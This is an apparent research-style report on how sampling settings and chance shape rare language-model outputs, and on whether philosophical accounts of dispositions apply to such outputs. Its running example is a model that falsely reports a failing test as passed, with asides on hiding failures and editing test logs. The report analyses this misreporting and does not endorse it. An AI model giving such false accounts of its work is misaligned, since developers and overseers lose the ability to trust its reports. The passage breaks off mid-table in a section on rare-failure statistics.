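# Does rare misbehavior in a language model's samples reveal a disposition or chance?

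## How sampling produces a rare output

A language model writes text by drawing one small piece at a time from a probability distribution. Because the draws are random, the same model can answer the same request in many ways, and some of the answers may be unwanted. In this report, a misbehavior is an output that the developer or user did not want and that a stated rule counts as bad. A sample, or run, is one complete output from the model, whether a single answer or a series of actions by a model that operates software.

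Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times on one task. In 9,999 runs the model reports its test results accurately, and in one run it reports that a failing test passed. Numbers stored in the model determine the probabilities of the possible outputs in advance, and a random number then picks one output. So both the model's disposition and chance contributed to the false report.

### From weights to an output distribution

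Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, called the vocabulary, that usually has tens of thousands of entries. A model stores a billion to a trillion numbers, called weights. Developers adjust them during training until the model predicts text well, and after that they stay fixed.

As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out, the weights turn the text so far into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. A function called the softmax then converts them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

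probability of token v = exp(score of v) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The system draws one token from the resulting list and adds it to the text. The weights then produce a new list for the next position, taking the added token into account, and this repeats until the system draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

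A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities that the model, with its sampling settings, gives to every possible output for a prompt (its input text). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, so nobody could write out all the probabilities, but the model's weights still determine every one. The per-sample rate of a misbehavior is the probability that one sample shows it, over a stated set of prompts and settings. For one fixed prompt, this is called the elicitation probability.

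### What the random number contributes

Aboulalaâ compares drawing a token to throwing a dart at a line of length 1. The line is divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability, and the dart is equally likely to land anywhere on it. A token with probability 0.45 is therefore hit 45% of the time. The weights set the length of every piece before the throw, so the dart adds no information about language.

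Random sampling explains why the false report appeared in one run and not in the run before it, but the model set the probabilities of the tokens that led to the report.

A computer's draw is not strictly random. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, separates the computation of the probabilities, which is deterministic, from the draw, for which machines use a pseudo-random number generator. This is a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a stream of numbers that look random. Running the model again with the same seed and the same probabilities gives the same output. Some software lets users do this. For example, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a seed for each request in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

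A fixed seed makes an output repeatable, but which output it gives depends on how a programmer wrote the sampler as well as on the model. A common alternative to the dart, the Gumbel-max trick, adds random noise to every score and takes the token with the highest total. Aboulalaâ shows that it gives each token exactly the same probability as the dart does, but the two methods will often pick different tokens from the same seed. Swapping one for the other would therefore move the false test report to other seeds without changing its rate. Beckers prefers to treat the draw as truly random and ignore the generator underneath. This seems the right choice for the dispute over the log, because the rate does not depend on which generator the programmer picked.

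### Why "the model could say this" is trivially true

The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability at every position, because the exponential of any number is positive. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every model of this kind gives some probability to any finite text, including any misbehavior a person could write down. The fact that the model in the log could produce a particular output therefore doesn't distinguish it from the others.

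Training does not reduce any output's probability to zero. The usual training criterion imposes an unlimited penalty on a model that gives zero probability to something in its training data, but it does not directly penalize leaving some probability on text absent from the data. Post-training, the later stage in which developers reward the answers that people prefer, also makes outputs less likely without removing them. In Aboulalaâ's formula for the ideal result of post-training, each output's earlier probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and the total is then rescaled to 1. Here r is the output's reward, and β sets how firmly the procedure holds the model to its starting point. An output whose reward is 10β lower than a rival's keeps about 1/22,000 of its earlier probability relative to that rival. The formula therefore predicts a small remaining probability for behavior that training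 discouraged, and also for gibberish.

Aboulalaâ puts the combined probability of all the implausible tokens at a typical position at a few percent. If the figure is 3%, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one of them, because the chance of avoiding them throughout is 0.97^500, or about two in ten million. A single implausible token can spoil the rest of the text, since every later probability depends on it.

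For this reason engineers usually truncate the distribution before they draw from it. Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens. Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. The number of tokens it keeps varies with the position, so it may keep only one after "The capital of France is" and hundreds after "The story begins with".

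Truncating the distribution gives some texts a probability of exactly zero, so the model could not produce them at that setting. The number of such texts depends on the threshold. AWS's *Request and Response*, a guide for developers who use Claude models through Amazon's cloud, gives a default top-p threshold of 0.999. If one token has a probability of 0.998 and another has 0.002, that threshold keeps both, because the first alone falls just short of 0.999. A threshold of 0.95 would remove the second.

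### Temperature, and what a rate belongs to

The sampler divides every score by the temperature, T, before it applies the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position: an ordinary one with a probability of 99.9%, and one with a probability of 0.1% that can lead to misbehavior. At temperature 0.5, the sampler squares both probabilities, which gives about 0.998 for the ordinary token and 0.000001 for the rare one. After rescaling, the rare token has a probability of about one in a million. At temperature 1.5, the sampler raises both probabilities to the power of two thirds. The rare token's 0.001 becomes 0.01 and the ordinary token's 0.999 barely changes, so after rescaling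 the rare token has a probability of about 1%. With top-p at 0.95, the ordinary token meets the threshold alone, so the sampler excludes the rare one.

| Setting | Probability of the rare token | Expected appearances in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 0.6 | about 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Temperature 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Temperature 1.5 | about 1 in 100 | 99 |
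| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row, but the rate varies by a factor of nearly ten thousand even among the rows where truncation doesn't remove the token altogether. Beckers remarks that different settings "effectively correspond to different LLMs" (large language models). Because the rate depends on both the weights and the settings, the claim that a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs is incomplete until it names the settings.

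This matters in practice because people who test a model may use different sampling settings from people who use it. According to Aboulalaâ, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs all set temperature to 1.0 by default, but the companies do not disclose what they use in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, reports a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Someone who measured the two-token example at temperature 1 and applied the result at 0.6 would overstate the rate a hundredfold, and a top-p of 0.95 would reduce the actual rate to zero.

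Some developers have since taken these controls away. Anthropic documents that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error when a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. That narrows the gap between test and use for these controls, but other settings can still differ. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before and while it answers. It defaults to medium, whereas Claude Opus 5 defaulted to high. A developer who switches between these two models without setting an effort level therefore changes both the model and the effort level, and either could cause a difference in the rate of misbehavior.

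### Runs at temperature zero still differ

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. In the limiting case, called greedy decoding, the sampler always picks the most likely token instead of drawing at random, so 10,000 runs on one prompt should be identical.

Outputs for the same prompt often differ even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports an experiment in which researchers gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

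The texts differed because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a typical machine, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size varies with the server's load, which no single user can see or control. When the researchers replaced the routines responsible with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

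Rounding can only do this where two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", with "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. A tiny error swaps their order, and the rest of the recipe may then differ. An error that small could not move a token at 0.1% ahead of one at 99.9%. The 8 runs in 1,000 therefore show how often the state of the server changed the order of two nearly tied tokens, not that the model gave "New York City" a probability of 0.8%. The count might have been different on a quieter or busier day.

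Joshi and colleagues also argue that tests at temperature zero understate the risk of rare and dangerous outputs. This is true of misbehavior that begins with an unlikely token, because greedy decoding never picks such a token. Their objection that making deterministic output the normal goal hides the distribution is less persuasive, because a tester who uses deterministic routines like those Thinking Machines Lab built, with a new seed for each run, can still sample from the whole distribution and can also replay any run that looks bad. These routines are slower, and LMSYS reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode. Measuring rates requires what Joshi and colleagues call distributional reproducibility, meaning that repeated tests draw from the same distribution even though individual outputs differ. Suppliers can disrupt it without notice by putting a new version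 of a model behind an old name.

### One unlikely step, then a likely continuation

Suppose the false test report in the log runs to 300 tokens, with grammatical sentences and a consistent account of which tests ran and what they returned. Could a series of accidents have produced it?

If only one token at each position would have kept the false story going, and each was an independent accident with a probability of one in a hundred, the whole 300-token report would have a probability of 0.01^300, or 10^-600. No feasible number of runs would produce it. Even if ten tokens would have worked at each position, each with a probability of one in a hundred, the probability would still be only 10^-300.

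Suppose the model writes "The last test fails, so I will" and the next token is "fix" with a probability of 99.8% and "skip" with a probability of 0.2%. Later probabilities depend on which token is drawn, and after "skip", 90% of the continuations end in a report that leaves out the failure. The rate of the misbehavior is 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018, or 0.18%, so about 18 out of 10,000 runs would show it. Each of these runs needs only one unlikely draw, because the text that follows is ordinary for a model that has already written "skip".

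The Feynman runs diverged in the same way, though harmlessly and because of rounding rather than a random draw. The texts were identical until one token differed, and each continued fluently from there.

If the continuation stays at 90%, the unlikely step needs a probability of about 0.011% to produce the misbehavior in one run in 10,000, as in the original case. Smaller chances at several points in a run could add up to the same rate. A model that works on a task for an hour may write tens of thousands of tokens. If it had a one in 100 million chance of turning toward the misbehavior at each of 10,000 positions, the total would again be about one in 10,000. In practice the chance varies by position, and a few positions probably account for most of it, but the chances add up in the same way.

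Temperature has its largest effect at the opening step. In the example with "fix" and "skip", a temperature of 0.5 would cut the chance of "skip" from 0.2% to about 0.0004%. The rate of the false report would fall at least 400-fold, even if every continuation from "skip" led to it.

Coherence is good evidence that the output was not a series of independent accidents, but it is much weaker evidence about the opening step. Sampling may have drawn a stray word that happened to lead somewhere bad, and the model then wrote text consistent with it. Or the weights may give a small but definite probability to leaving out bad news, and "skip" is just the word that usually begins the omission. The text of a single run looks the same in both cases. Resampling from just before the step and from just after it can show whether the step made the difference.

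### Compare classes of outputs, never single texts

Any particular long text is improbable, even if each of its tokens was likely. If each token in a 300-token text had a 90% probability, the whole text had a probability of 0.9^300, or about two in a hundred trillion. Most of the 9,999 accurate reports in the log were similarly improbable. The low probability of the false report's exact wording therefore doesn't show that the report was a fluke, since the same reasoning would make the accurate reports flukes too.

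Aboulalaâ makes a related point with a biased coin that comes up heads 90% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most likely single sequence is all heads, but its probability is only about 1 in 38,000, so it will rarely occur. A particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely. Yet the chance of getting exactly ten tails in some order is 13%, because there are more than 17 trillion such orders.

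The meaningful comparison is therefore between the class of outputs that a stated rule counts as misbehavior and the class of all other outputs. The 90% in the example above was the probability of a class, since it covered every wording of a report that leaves out the failure, although each wording has a minute probability. The estimate of 10 to the minus 600 was also the probability of a class, since it assumed that only one token at each position would have kept the story going and that no other wording existed. A rule that covers only outright false statements will give a different rate from the same log than a rule that also covers omissions.

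### Two kinds of noise and three claims

People who call the one bad run "noise" may mean either output randomness or estimation error. Output randomness is chance in which output the system draws. The dart and the rounding differences at temperature zero are both examples. Output randomness is compatible with a fixed rate. A fair die, for instance, is random on every throw but still has a rate of one in six for each face. Estimation error is the gap between the rate in a test and the true rate. If the developer repeated the 10,000 runs, the misbehavior might turn up three times or not at all, with no change in the model. More runs shrink estimation error but don't make the next draw any less random.

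The disagreement over the log also mixes three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the model can produce the output. Under untruncated sampling this is true without running the model, and under truncated sampling a single run that produces the output is enough to show it. The second is that the misbehavior has a certain rate. Establishing that takes a count, a rule for what counts, a stated set of prompts and settings, and an allowance for estimation error. The third, which the first person in the example was making, is the stronger claim that the output comes from a lasting feature of the model that brings out this behavior under certain conditions. Philosophers call such a feature a disposition, such as the fragility of a glass that has never broken. Knowing the exact rate would not settle whether the model has one. A rate of one in 10,000 could come from stray words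 that occasionally lead to misbehavior, or from a tendency to hide failures that appears on one prompt in a thousand, and only rarely on that prompt.

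## What it takes for a model to have a disposition

Philosophers have argued since the 1920s over what it takes for a thing to have a disposition. Their usual example is a fragile glass that never breaks. The false test report presents the reverse problem, because the unusual response did occur, once in 10,000 runs, and the question is whether it came from a standing property of the model. The main accounts of dispositions give different answers, partly because philosophers built them around things like glasses, which nearly always break when hit hard enough.

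### The conditional analysis, finks and masks

The simplest account of dispositions is the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed between 1949 and 1960. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) states it, an object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if it were the case that C. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

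For the false report, C is the developer's prompt and M is reporting that a failing test passed. If the developer ran the model on that prompt again, it would almost certainly report accurately, so on this analysis the model has no disposition to report falsely.

The analysis also has the less welcome result that the model lacks a disposition to report accurately. Vetter (2013) explains in *Multi-track dispositions* that, on the standard theory, "if A happened, C would happen" is true only if C happens in all the closest possible worlds where A happens. Possible worlds are complete ways things could have gone, and the closest are those most like the actual world. Worlds that differ only in which random number the sampler drew seem equally close, and in a few of them the model reports falsely. So, strictly speaking, it is false that the model would report accurately.

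The analysis fails for simpler things as well. In 1994 C. B. Martin described an electro-fink, a device that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, so the analysis wrongly implies that it is live. On a reverse cycle, the device makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a sorcerer who would make a fragile glass sturdy the instant anything struck it. Because the glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, Lewis concludes that it is as fragile as they are, although it would not break if struck.

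A mask, by contrast, leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. The usual example is packing material that keeps a fragile glass from breaking. In Alexander Bird's 1998 example, which *Teleological Dispositions* retells, someone swallows poison but could take the antidote in time. The substance is still poisonous even if it doesn't kill them. A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. Lewis describes a Hater of Styrofoam who tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck, so the dish would end up broken even though it isn't fragile.

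All of these can occur with a deployed model. If a company's software sent every prompt that looked like a test to a safer model, the software would act as a fink. A filter that deletes false reports before the user sees them is a mask, and so is a top-p threshold that removes the token they begin with. A bug in the surrounding program that changed "failed" to "passed" would mimic a disposition that the model lacks. In each case, the output log would be misleading evidence about the weights.

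Some philosophers defend the simple analysis by describing the cases differently. Choi and Gundersen hold that a glass in packing material is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. By the same reasoning, a filtered model is not disposed to report falsely, only to report falsely when unfiltered. Lewis suspected that the choice between talk of masks and more detailed conditions might be only "a difference between styles of book-keeping". The two descriptions predict the same outputs if the conditions are spelled out in full.

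A vaguer defense is to say that the glass would break "other things being equal". Critics answer that if nobody can say which things must be equal, the claim is trivial, because any case where the glass doesn't break can count as one where other things weren't equal. A warning that a model would misbehave "under the right conditions" has the same problem if its author can identify those conditions only by the misbehavior.

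Interference can also come from inside the object. Choi imagines an object that has the microstructure of a fragile glass, but also a second internal property that would destroy that microstructure if the object were struck. He denies that it is fragile. Lewis allows that a single glass can be disposed both to break when struck and not to break when struck. Post-training may leave a model in a similar state, with weights that still support an old behavior and newer patterns that suppress it. On Lewis's view, such a model could still have the old disposition, while on Choi's it would have lost it.

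Lewis repaired the conditional analysis by looking for a cause inside the object. Roughly, on his analysis, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause r. An intrinsic property is one a thing has regardless of its surroundings, and Lewis calls B the causal basis of the disposition. The sorcerer's glass therefore counts as fragile, since it would break if it were struck and kept its molecular structure. But a model that keeps all its weights will still report accurately nearly every time. Lewis's formula covers the false report only if "would cause" becomes "would give a certain probability of".

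### Propensities, atoms and Humphreys's objection

Karl Popper treated probability as a disposition in *The Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (1959). Many theorists at the time held that a probability is a frequency in a long series of similar events. Popper imagined a long series of throws with a loaded die that shows a six one time in four, with a few throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is still one in four, but each throw of the fair die has a one in six probability of showing a six. He concluded that the probability belongs to the physical arrangement that produces each throw, and he called it a propensity.

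Suppose the company had sent three of the developer's 10,000 runs to an older model. The log would still contain one false report in 10,000 runs, but in those three runs the chance of a false report would have depended on the older model's weights and settings. In Popper's theory, the prompt, weights and settings together have a propensity to yield a false report, and they had it in the 9,999 accurate runs too. A disposition may rarely produce its effect. Carbon-14 has a half-life of 5,730 years, so an atom of it has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of decaying in any given year. It is disposed to decay because its nucleus, with six protons and eight neutrons, is unstable, whereas a carbon-12 nucleus, with six of each, is stable. A carbon-14 atom that has lasted 10,000 years had this disposition throughout.

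Paul Humphreys raised the best-known objection to Popper's propensity theory of probability in *Why Propensities Cannot Be Probabilities* (1985). Under the rules of probability, we can calculate the probability of A given B from the probability of B given A and the separate probabilities of A and B. Propensities do not reverse in this way, because they run from causes to effects. A prompt may have a propensity to produce a false report, but the report has no propensity to produce the prompt that came before it. So at least some probabilities are not propensities, and Popper's theory cannot explain probability in general.

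The objection does little to weaken the claim about the model, because the softmax defines the probability of each output given a prompt, which runs from cause to effect. The objection does matter when reasoning from an output back to its cause. The probability that the model has a hidden tendency, given that one false report appeared, is a measure of evidence. Calculating it requires an estimate of how common such tendencies are, as well as knowledge of the model's propensities.

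A developer might ask what the model would have written in a bad run if the prompt had been worded slightly differently. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. answer with a method based on the Gumbel-max trick, which favors outputs close to the one that actually occurred. A run that ended in a false report would therefore tend to end in one after a small rewording too. Beckers argues that this closeness is a bias, useful for some purposes and harmful for others. Under what he calls the simple semantics, the answer is a fresh draw from the distribution for the new prompt, unaffected by the actual output. His approach seems preferable for questions about dispositions, because it doesn't count one lucky or unlucky random number as a feature of the model.

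### Dispositions that come in degrees

A champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler, but a conditional is simply true or false. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, count such comparisons among five further problems for conditional analyses. Another is the Achilles' heel. A sturdy concrete block might shatter if someone dropped it on one particular corner, at exactly the right angle and force. That conditional is true of the block, but nobody would call the block fragile.

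Manley and Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to give response M in conditions C if and only if it would give M in some suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is a scenario specific enough to fix everything that causally affects the response. For example, a block breaks in a tiny share of the cases in which someone drops it, while a glass breaks in a large share.

A C-case for a model includes the sampler's random seed if one treats the draw as the output of a deterministic program. About one seed in 10,000 then leads to the false report, and these seeds are like the weak corner of the block. If one instead treats the draw as truly random, as Beckers prefers, no case settles the outcome, so Manley and Wasserman's proportion has to become an average chance over cases. For a fixed prompt, both treatments give one in 10,000, which would rarely count as a suitable proportion if "suitable"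 means anything near a majority.

Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* (2014) starts from possibility instead, a view she developed in her book *Potentiality* (2015). Dictionaries define "fragile" as "easily destroyed" and "soluble" as "capable of being dissolved", with no mention of a trigger. On her account, a disposition consists in what a thing can do and how easily it can do it. This suits dispositions with no evident stimulus, such as a drainpipe's disposition to leak. It also suits the false report, since the developer used the same prompt in every run and nothing distinguished the run that went wrong.

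Vetter measures how easily a thing gives a response by the proportion of possible cases in which it does so, and she expects that proportion to be small. Even a champagne glass stays whole in most cases, because it is usually safe on a table or shelf. Fragile things break in more cases than sturdy ones. How many cases are enough depends on context, so a part that counts as fragile in an aircraft may not count as fragile in a kitchen.

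Whether one false report in 10,000 runs shows a disposition to misreport depends on how often comparable models do the same. If they gave false reports once in ten million runs, this model would be a thousand times more prone to them, and a developer could reasonably say that it tends to misreport. But if they did so once in a hundred runs, this model would be unusually reliable.

Vetter also separates words like "fragile" from words like "breakable". A single breakage proves that a thing is breakable but not that it is fragile, since even steel bridges sometimes break. Likewise, one false report proves that a model can report falsely but leaves open whether it does so easily.

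Vetter considers the variety of situations that trigger a behavior as well as its frequency. She compares Ann, who gets angry whenever someone shouts at her and never otherwise, with Betty, who sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, stare at her, politely ask her to wait or fail to serve the dessert she wanted. Even if both got angry in about the same share of cases, Vetter would call Betty more irascible, because the situations that anger her are harder to avoid. False reports across many kinds of task would therefore be stronger grounds for ascribing a general tendency to a model than the same number on one kind of task.

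Both accounts face a measurement problem, because there are infinitely many possible cases and counting doesn't yield a proportion of an infinite set. For a single prompt, the sampler solves this by giving each output a definite probability. A claim that covers many prompts also needs a way to weight the prompts. If every possible string of tokens counted equally, nearly all the cases would be gibberish, and weights based on what users actually type would change as the users did. Vetter suggests using a finite set of cases that vary the external circumstances as widely as possible, and accepting some vagueness. A good test suite does roughly this, though two good suites could still yield different degrees of the disposition for the same model.

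### Four positions on the rare output

A fair coin helps show where these accounts differ. The chance of ten heads in ten tosses is 1 in 1,024, so 10,000 rounds of ten tosses should produce about ten all-heads rounds. That is more often than the false report appeared, yet the coin has no disposition to favor heads. Every other sequence is equally likely, and no feature of the coin favors this one. In the carbon-14 atom, by contrast, the balance of protons and neutrons does favor decay. The atom and the coin both produce a rare outcome at a fixed rate, and the dispute over the model is partly about which of them it resembles.

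One position identifies the disposition with the whole output distribution, so that rare outputs belong to the model just as common ones do. In support of this, the same weights and softmax produce the probabilities of both the accurate report and the false one, and no step sorts outputs into genuine ones and accidents. The position also fits Beckers's description of a language model as a family of probability distributions, one for each prompt. But without truncation, every model gives some probability to every text, so every model would have a disposition toward every misbehavior and every string of gibberish. Defenders of the position can reply that only the size of the probability matters. In that case, "disposition" is another word for the rate, and the coin would also have a disposition toward ten heads.

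Requiring a disposition to show up in a sufficient share of cases stays closer to ordinary speech, since few people would call someone a liar over one lie in 10,000 statements. Manley and Wasserman's account and Vetter's both support this requirement, though Vetter's is less demanding. The requirement's weakness is that the share depends on what counts as a case, which neither account specifies. A carbon-14 atom will probably not decay in a given year, but it has a one-half chance of decaying over 5,730 years. Similarly, if a model gives a false report in one run in 10,000, a single run will almost certainly be accurate, but the chance of at least one false report in 10,000 independent runs is about 63%. The share may therefore be sufficient if one counts batches of runs but not if one counts single runs. Two people who agree on every fact about the model could still disagree about its disposition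 because one of them uses it far more than the other.

A third group would look for a stable causal basis and ignore the rate. On this view the atom has a disposition because its nucleus is unstable, and the coin lacks one because nothing in it favors heads. A model would need some feature of its weights that raises the probability of false reports in particular and keeps doing so when the wording of the task changes. But the weights as a whole are a causal basis for everything the model writes. Lewis's definition mainly requires that B be intrinsic and do the causing, so it would count writing gibberish as a disposition too. The position needs a narrower test, such as whether changing the feature would lower the rate of false reports while leaving most other behavior unchanged.

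In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield (2008) raises a different difficulty, that some dispositions may have no causal basis. He is concerned with the fundamental properties of nature. A language model is built from parts that engineers can inspect, so this possibility does little to weaken the position here.

The fourth position is that the weights support many characters and a rare output shows one of them. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed the idea in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the user asks questions and then asks for the answer. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier replies, because no single object was fixed at the start. Shanahan and his colleagues say the model likewise keeps open a range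 of characters consistent with the conversation so far. On this view, the false report came from a character that cuts corners, which the weights can produce because the training text contains such people. This explains why the report was coherent once it had begun.

Attributing a false report to a character the model took on doesn't explain why that character appeared in one run in 10,000 instead of one in 100. The chance that the character appears depends on the weights, so this view replaces a disposition to report falsely with a disposition to take on a character that reports falsely. Also, for any output, one can invent a character who would have written it, so attributing an output to a character is informative only if it lets us predict what else the model will write in the same conversation.

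Of the four requirements, a causal basis is the most plausible way to distinguish the atom from the coin without an arbitrary threshold. It is also the hardest to check, because it requires evidence about the model's internals or about how the rate responds to deliberate changes.

### Whether the false report expresses a belief

Calling the rare behavior "a tendency to hide failures" implies more than how often it occurs. It suggests that the model has something like a belief that the test failed and a desire that the user not find out. Some philosophers explain beliefs and desires as dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which people desire an outcome when they are inclined to act in ways that would produce it if their beliefs were true. They believe a claim when they are inclined to act in ways that would fulfill their desires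 if that claim and their other beliefs were true.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents meet these conditions. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. In one simulated town, an agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party invited every resident and asked them for suggestions. The evidence that the agent had this desire was its whole pattern of behavior, which would be hard to explain without the goal.

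By that standard, one false report is very weak evidence of a wish to deceive. Under a dispositional theory, one would look for other behavior that serves the same end, such as editing the test log or evading a direct question about the result. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument also relies on the files in which an agent stores its beliefs and goals as sentences, so it supports a weaker conclusion about a model without such files.

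Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, and that a being with only some of the relevant dispositions is a borderline case of a believer. If he is right and models are not conscious, they are borderline believers at best. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief and desire do not require consciousness. They add that humans could plausibly know that an alien species had beliefs without knowing whether it was conscious.

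Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test the question statistically by treating a belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that each output reflects with some noise. They used 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predictions of social science experiments) and asked models for 16 different judgments or decisions about each case. They then estimated the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, it predicted 60% to 90% of the variation in those remaining answers, and for weaker models it predicted much less.

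Smolin and Wilder's equation shows how a model with an unchanging belief could occasionally give an answer that contradicts it. For a yes-or-no decision, the log-odds of "yes" are a constant plus a multiple of the log-odds of the belief. If the constant is 0 and the multiple is 2, values chosen here for illustration, then a belief of 0.99, which has odds of 99 to 1, gives "yes" odds of 99 squared, or 9,801 to 1. The model would answer "no" about once in 10,000 runs, so a rare false answer need not reveal a second, hidden belief. But Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to ordinary decisions, with too few cases to check it at rates this low. In a model that does hide failures, the same number of false answers could have a different cause.

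Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would reject the question. They argue that a speaker's intentions determine what words mean on a given occasion. If someone says a bat is stuck in the window, "bat" refers to an animal or to sports equipment depending on what the speaker intended. They argue that language models lack such intentions, so their outputs have no literal meaning. If so, the model never asserted that the test passed.

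Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is compatible with the developer's count. They accept that outputs seem meaningful and that readers can gain knowledge from them, and readers can also pick up false beliefs. A rule for misbehavior can depend on how an ordinary reader would take the text, whether or not the model meant anything by it. But their argument would rule out inferring "this model lies" from "this model produces misleading reports".

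### Weights, whole system or single conversation

Lewis's view that dispositions are intrinsic supports ascribing a model's dispositions to its weights, since they stay the same while prompts and settings change. He gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie will come to grief, but Lewis ascribes the dangerous disposition to the brother. Suppose a model reports failures honestly only because the company's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation, requires it. The honest reporting then depends on the system prompt, as the danger of bothering Willie depends on his brother, and someone who downloaded the weights and ran them without that prompt could see a different rate of honest reporting.

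Weights alone produce no text, however, and the rate of misbehavior changes with the sampling temperature. Another of Lewis's examples fits this case better. He and a certain disc are disposed so that, if they came together, he would have a sensation of yellow. We can ascribe the disposition to the disc, to Lewis or to the pair, and in ordinary cases the choice makes no difference. It matters when one of the two changes, as the sampling settings do when a developer lowers the temperature.

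Some dispositions depend on surroundings. Vetter borrows Jennifer McKitrick's example of a city whose vulnerability to attack depends partly on defenses outside its borders. A chatbot service is similar because its users interact with the weights, sampler, system prompt and filters together, so the rate of misbehavior that affects them is the rate for that combination. Popper likewise attributes propensities to the whole arrangement. A developer who publishes weights for others to run has to ask about the weights themselves, and the natural method is Vetter's, which holds the object fixed and varies its circumstances. The rate found this way may differ widely from the service's rate without contradiction.

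A disposition could also belong to something more specific than the weights. Smolin and Wilder list as candidates the base model, a model in a particular persona, and an instance, meaning the model together with the text so far in one conversation. To compare them, they let a model reason for a while, then split the run into several branches and measured how closely the branches' beliefs agreed. Beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the base model's.

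In the earlier example, writing the token "skip" raised the chance of a misleading report from 0.18% to 90%. By any of the standards above, an instance that has already written "skip" is strongly disposed to misreport, although the model may not be.

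## What zero failures, or one, in a test can show

Most accounts of dispositions need some idea of how often the model misbehaves, and a developer starts by counting failures. In the original example, the developer found one false report in 10,000 runs. If the developer had stopped after 5,000 runs, they would have had an even chance of finding none. Either count would be compatible with a wide range of rates.

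### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves in each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 in 100, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be about 1 in 23,000, so a developer who saw 1,000 clean runs could dismiss that rate. If p were 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 37%, so a clean test would be unsurprising.

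Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound after a clean test is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05. Its logarithm is about −4.6, so the bound becomes 4.6/n.

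Writers usually credit the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who explained it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline with no fatal accidents. The rule is probably older, since *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug safety specialists, finds it in the medical literature from 1975 and calls its origin unknown.

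| Runs with no failure | 95% bound (3/n) | 99% bound (4.6/n) | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
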